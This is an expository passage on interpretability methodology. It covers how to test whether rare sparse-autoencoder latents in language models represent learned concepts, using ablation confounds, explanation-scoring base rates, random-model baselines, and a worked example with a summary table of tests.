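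A large effect on the loss can be misleading evidence that a latent represents a real concept. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much removing them raised the loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The cause was a single direction that accounted for most of the variance in the activations. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct this direction with many different combinations of latents. Each of those latents also points partly in other directions, and these unwanted parts cancel when the latents fire together. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the unwanted part of each top latent's contribution and kept its share of the dominant direction. The loss rose by 88–100% as much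 as when they removed the whole contribution.

Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction fixed this. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It is therefore worth checking whether one direction dominates the activations before taking a large effect as evidence of a concept. Control changes of equal size should also expose some of these latents, because part of the damage may come from the size of the change alone.

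This result is compatible with another from GPT-2 that seems to conflict with it. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents and found that removing unstable ones had much less effect on both reconstruction and prediction than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents. The problem that Delisle and Tan identified affects about 1% of latents, which dominate the top of a ranking but would make up little of a random sample.

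A small effect doesn't rule out a concept either. Other latents may carry the same information, or the model may use it only in a later sentence.

### Why can a bad explanation of a rare latent score well?

Researchers often have a language model read the text that activates a latent most strongly, write an explanation, and use it to predict where the latent fires on other text. For rare latents, the score for these predictions depends heavily on how many tokens in the test don't activate the latent.

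Suppose that a latent has density $p$. An explanation correctly matches a share $s$ of its firings and wrongly matches a share $q$ of the tokens on which it is silent. The fraction of matches that are real firings is then

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+q\,(1-p)} .$$

If $p=10^{-6}$, $q=10^{-4}$ and the explanation matches every firing, only about 1% of its matches are true firings, so it describes something far more common than whatever activates the latent.

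Accuracy on random text would not reveal this. The overly broad explanation is right on 99.99% of tokens, and "this latent never fires" is right on 99.9999%. On a test with equal numbers of firing and silent tokens, "never fires" scores only 50%, but the overly broad explanation still scores 99.995%, because almost none of the silent tokens match it.

Bricken and colleagues encountered this problem when scoring Claude's explanations of latents. Their test included many more firings than ordinary text would, so they tried weighting each example by its real frequency. Nearly all the weight then went to random text where the latents did not fire. An explanation could score well by predicting zero almost everywhere, but even a small rate of false matches ruined the score, and many latents scored close to zero.

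The share of firings caught and the false-match rate are better reported separately. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-match rate is below $10^{-6}$ takes about 3 million tokens on which the latent doesn't fire, with no matches among them. Difficult examples are easier to get from near misses than from random text, but estimating the overall rate still requires random text.

It is also hard to find enough firings to test an explanation. Paulo and Belrose scored their explanations on 100 sequences where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't. For a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$, collecting 100 firings takes about a billion tokens. A language model can nearly always find a common theme in only five examples, so its explanation has to predict firings that it wasn't based on.

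### What would the tests find in a model that has learned nothing?

Even a correct explanation may describe the text rather than anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their language model and training another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". These latents are trivial to explain, and the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score in the automated test than the trained model's.

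Other measures did distinguish the two models. A human rater preferred the trained model's latents. Using explanations of those latents, Claude could pick out the output tokens that each one promotes with a median accuracy of 74%, but it did no better than chance for the shuffled model.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights, then scored explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. The scores were often similar, particularly for the larger models. When they fed a trained model random noise in place of token embeddings, the scores fell to about chance. A random network evidently preserves enough of its input's structure for an SAE to find interpretable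 latents.

A latent that detects one obscure surname could have a density of $10^{-7}$ and a perfect explanation even in a model that has never been trained, so a good explanation doesn't show that a rare latent represents a learned concept. Heap and colleagues suggest measuring how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers represent more abstract concepts, while in randomised models it stayed low. A narrow spread doesn't rule out a learned concept, because some concepts correspond to a single word.

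Agreement between seeds is a better way to tell a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the trained GPT-2 with a randomly initialised one, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated explanations of the random model's latents could still score highly. Shared text and architecture are therefore not enough to produce widespread agreement in this setting, but they can produce agreement on a particular group of latents, as Nanda's cluster shows.

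Data with known concepts can measure how often each test is wrong, but even the rarest concept in SynthSAEBench is thousands of times too common. A researcher could instead plant rare concepts in a real model's activations, for example by adding each of 100 random directions to the activations on one token in ten million, and then train the SAE as usual. Each planted concept would occur about 800 times in 8 billion tokens. The share of planted concepts that get a latent, and the share of those latents that pass each test, would show how much evidence a failed test provides at this density. This method can't calibrate the removal test, because the language model doesn't use the planted directions.

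### A latent that fired five times in 50 million tokens

Suppose a latent fires five times, each time in a passage about tuning harpsichords. The invented numbers below show how the evidence might accumulate, starting with the checks that take the least work.

1. **Count the sources.** Five independent firings put the density at about $10^{-7}$, with a 95% interval from $3\times10^{-8}$ to $2.3\times10^{-7}$. If they all came from copies of one web page, they would amount to a single observation. Here they come from four unrelated pages.
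2. **Check which other latents fire.** If hundreds of ultra-rare latents fired on the same tokens, this one would probably belong to a cluster with a shared encoder direction. Only two others do.
3. **Read the weights.** The encoder and decoder started out unrelated, and their dot product is now 0.9. The latent promotes the tokens "pitch", "strings" and "tuning". This makes a useless direction less likely and suggests what text to try.
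4. **Test new text.** The latent fires in 150 of 200 new passages about tuning harpsichords, in 4 of 200 about tuning pianos and in 1 of 200 about harpsichord concerts. Accidental firing is no longer a plausible explanation.
5. **Search more random text.** The passages in step 4 can't reveal unrelated inputs that also activate the latent. Another 290 million random tokens should contain about 29 firings. If all of them concern harpsichord tuning, then at least 90% of the latent's firings do, with 95% confidence. Five new firings would support a figure of only 55%.
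6. **Remove the latent.** On the 150 passages from step 4, removing it raises the loss on the following tokens by 0.3. Changes of equal size along the directions of other latents active at the same positions raise it by 0.05. The model probably uses this direction.
7. **Train another SAE.** It should have a different seed and different text. The researcher then looks for a latent that fires on the same 150 passages, because a cosine threshold of 0.7 could reject a direction learned from so few examples.

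By step 4, the rare-concept view is already much more plausible. A failure at that step would be harder to interpret. If the latent had fired in only 3 of the 200 tuning passages, the label would be wrong, but the original pages might still share something else, such as an unusual way of writing musical intervals. The researcher should test a few other explanations before calling the latent an artifact.

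| Test | Result that favours a concept | What this can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text and near misses | The latent fires on the concept and rarely on near misses | Accidental firing | It also fires on something nobody tested |
| Density and content across checkpoints | Both settle | A latent that is still dying | A useless latent held at a steady density |
| Encoder–decoder alignment | A dot product near 1 after an unrelated start | A latent that can't detect its own direction | The direction has no clear meaning |
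| Token scores from the weights | The top tokens are closely related | An arbitrary direction | The latent never fires on the concept |
| Another seed | A close match | An accident of the initial weights | A fault that this way of training always produces |
| Another model and other text | A latent with similar activations | A quirk of one model or sample | A fault of the method, or a pattern in the text |
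| Removal against equal changes | A clearly larger effect | A direction that the model ignores | A broken cancellation between latents |
| Explanation tested on new firings | Most firings caught, with very few false matches | A theme that fits only the original examples | A pattern in the text that the model never learned |
| The same tests on a random model | Far fewer latents pass | Text and architecture alone as the usual cause of a pass | An individual latent is still an exception |
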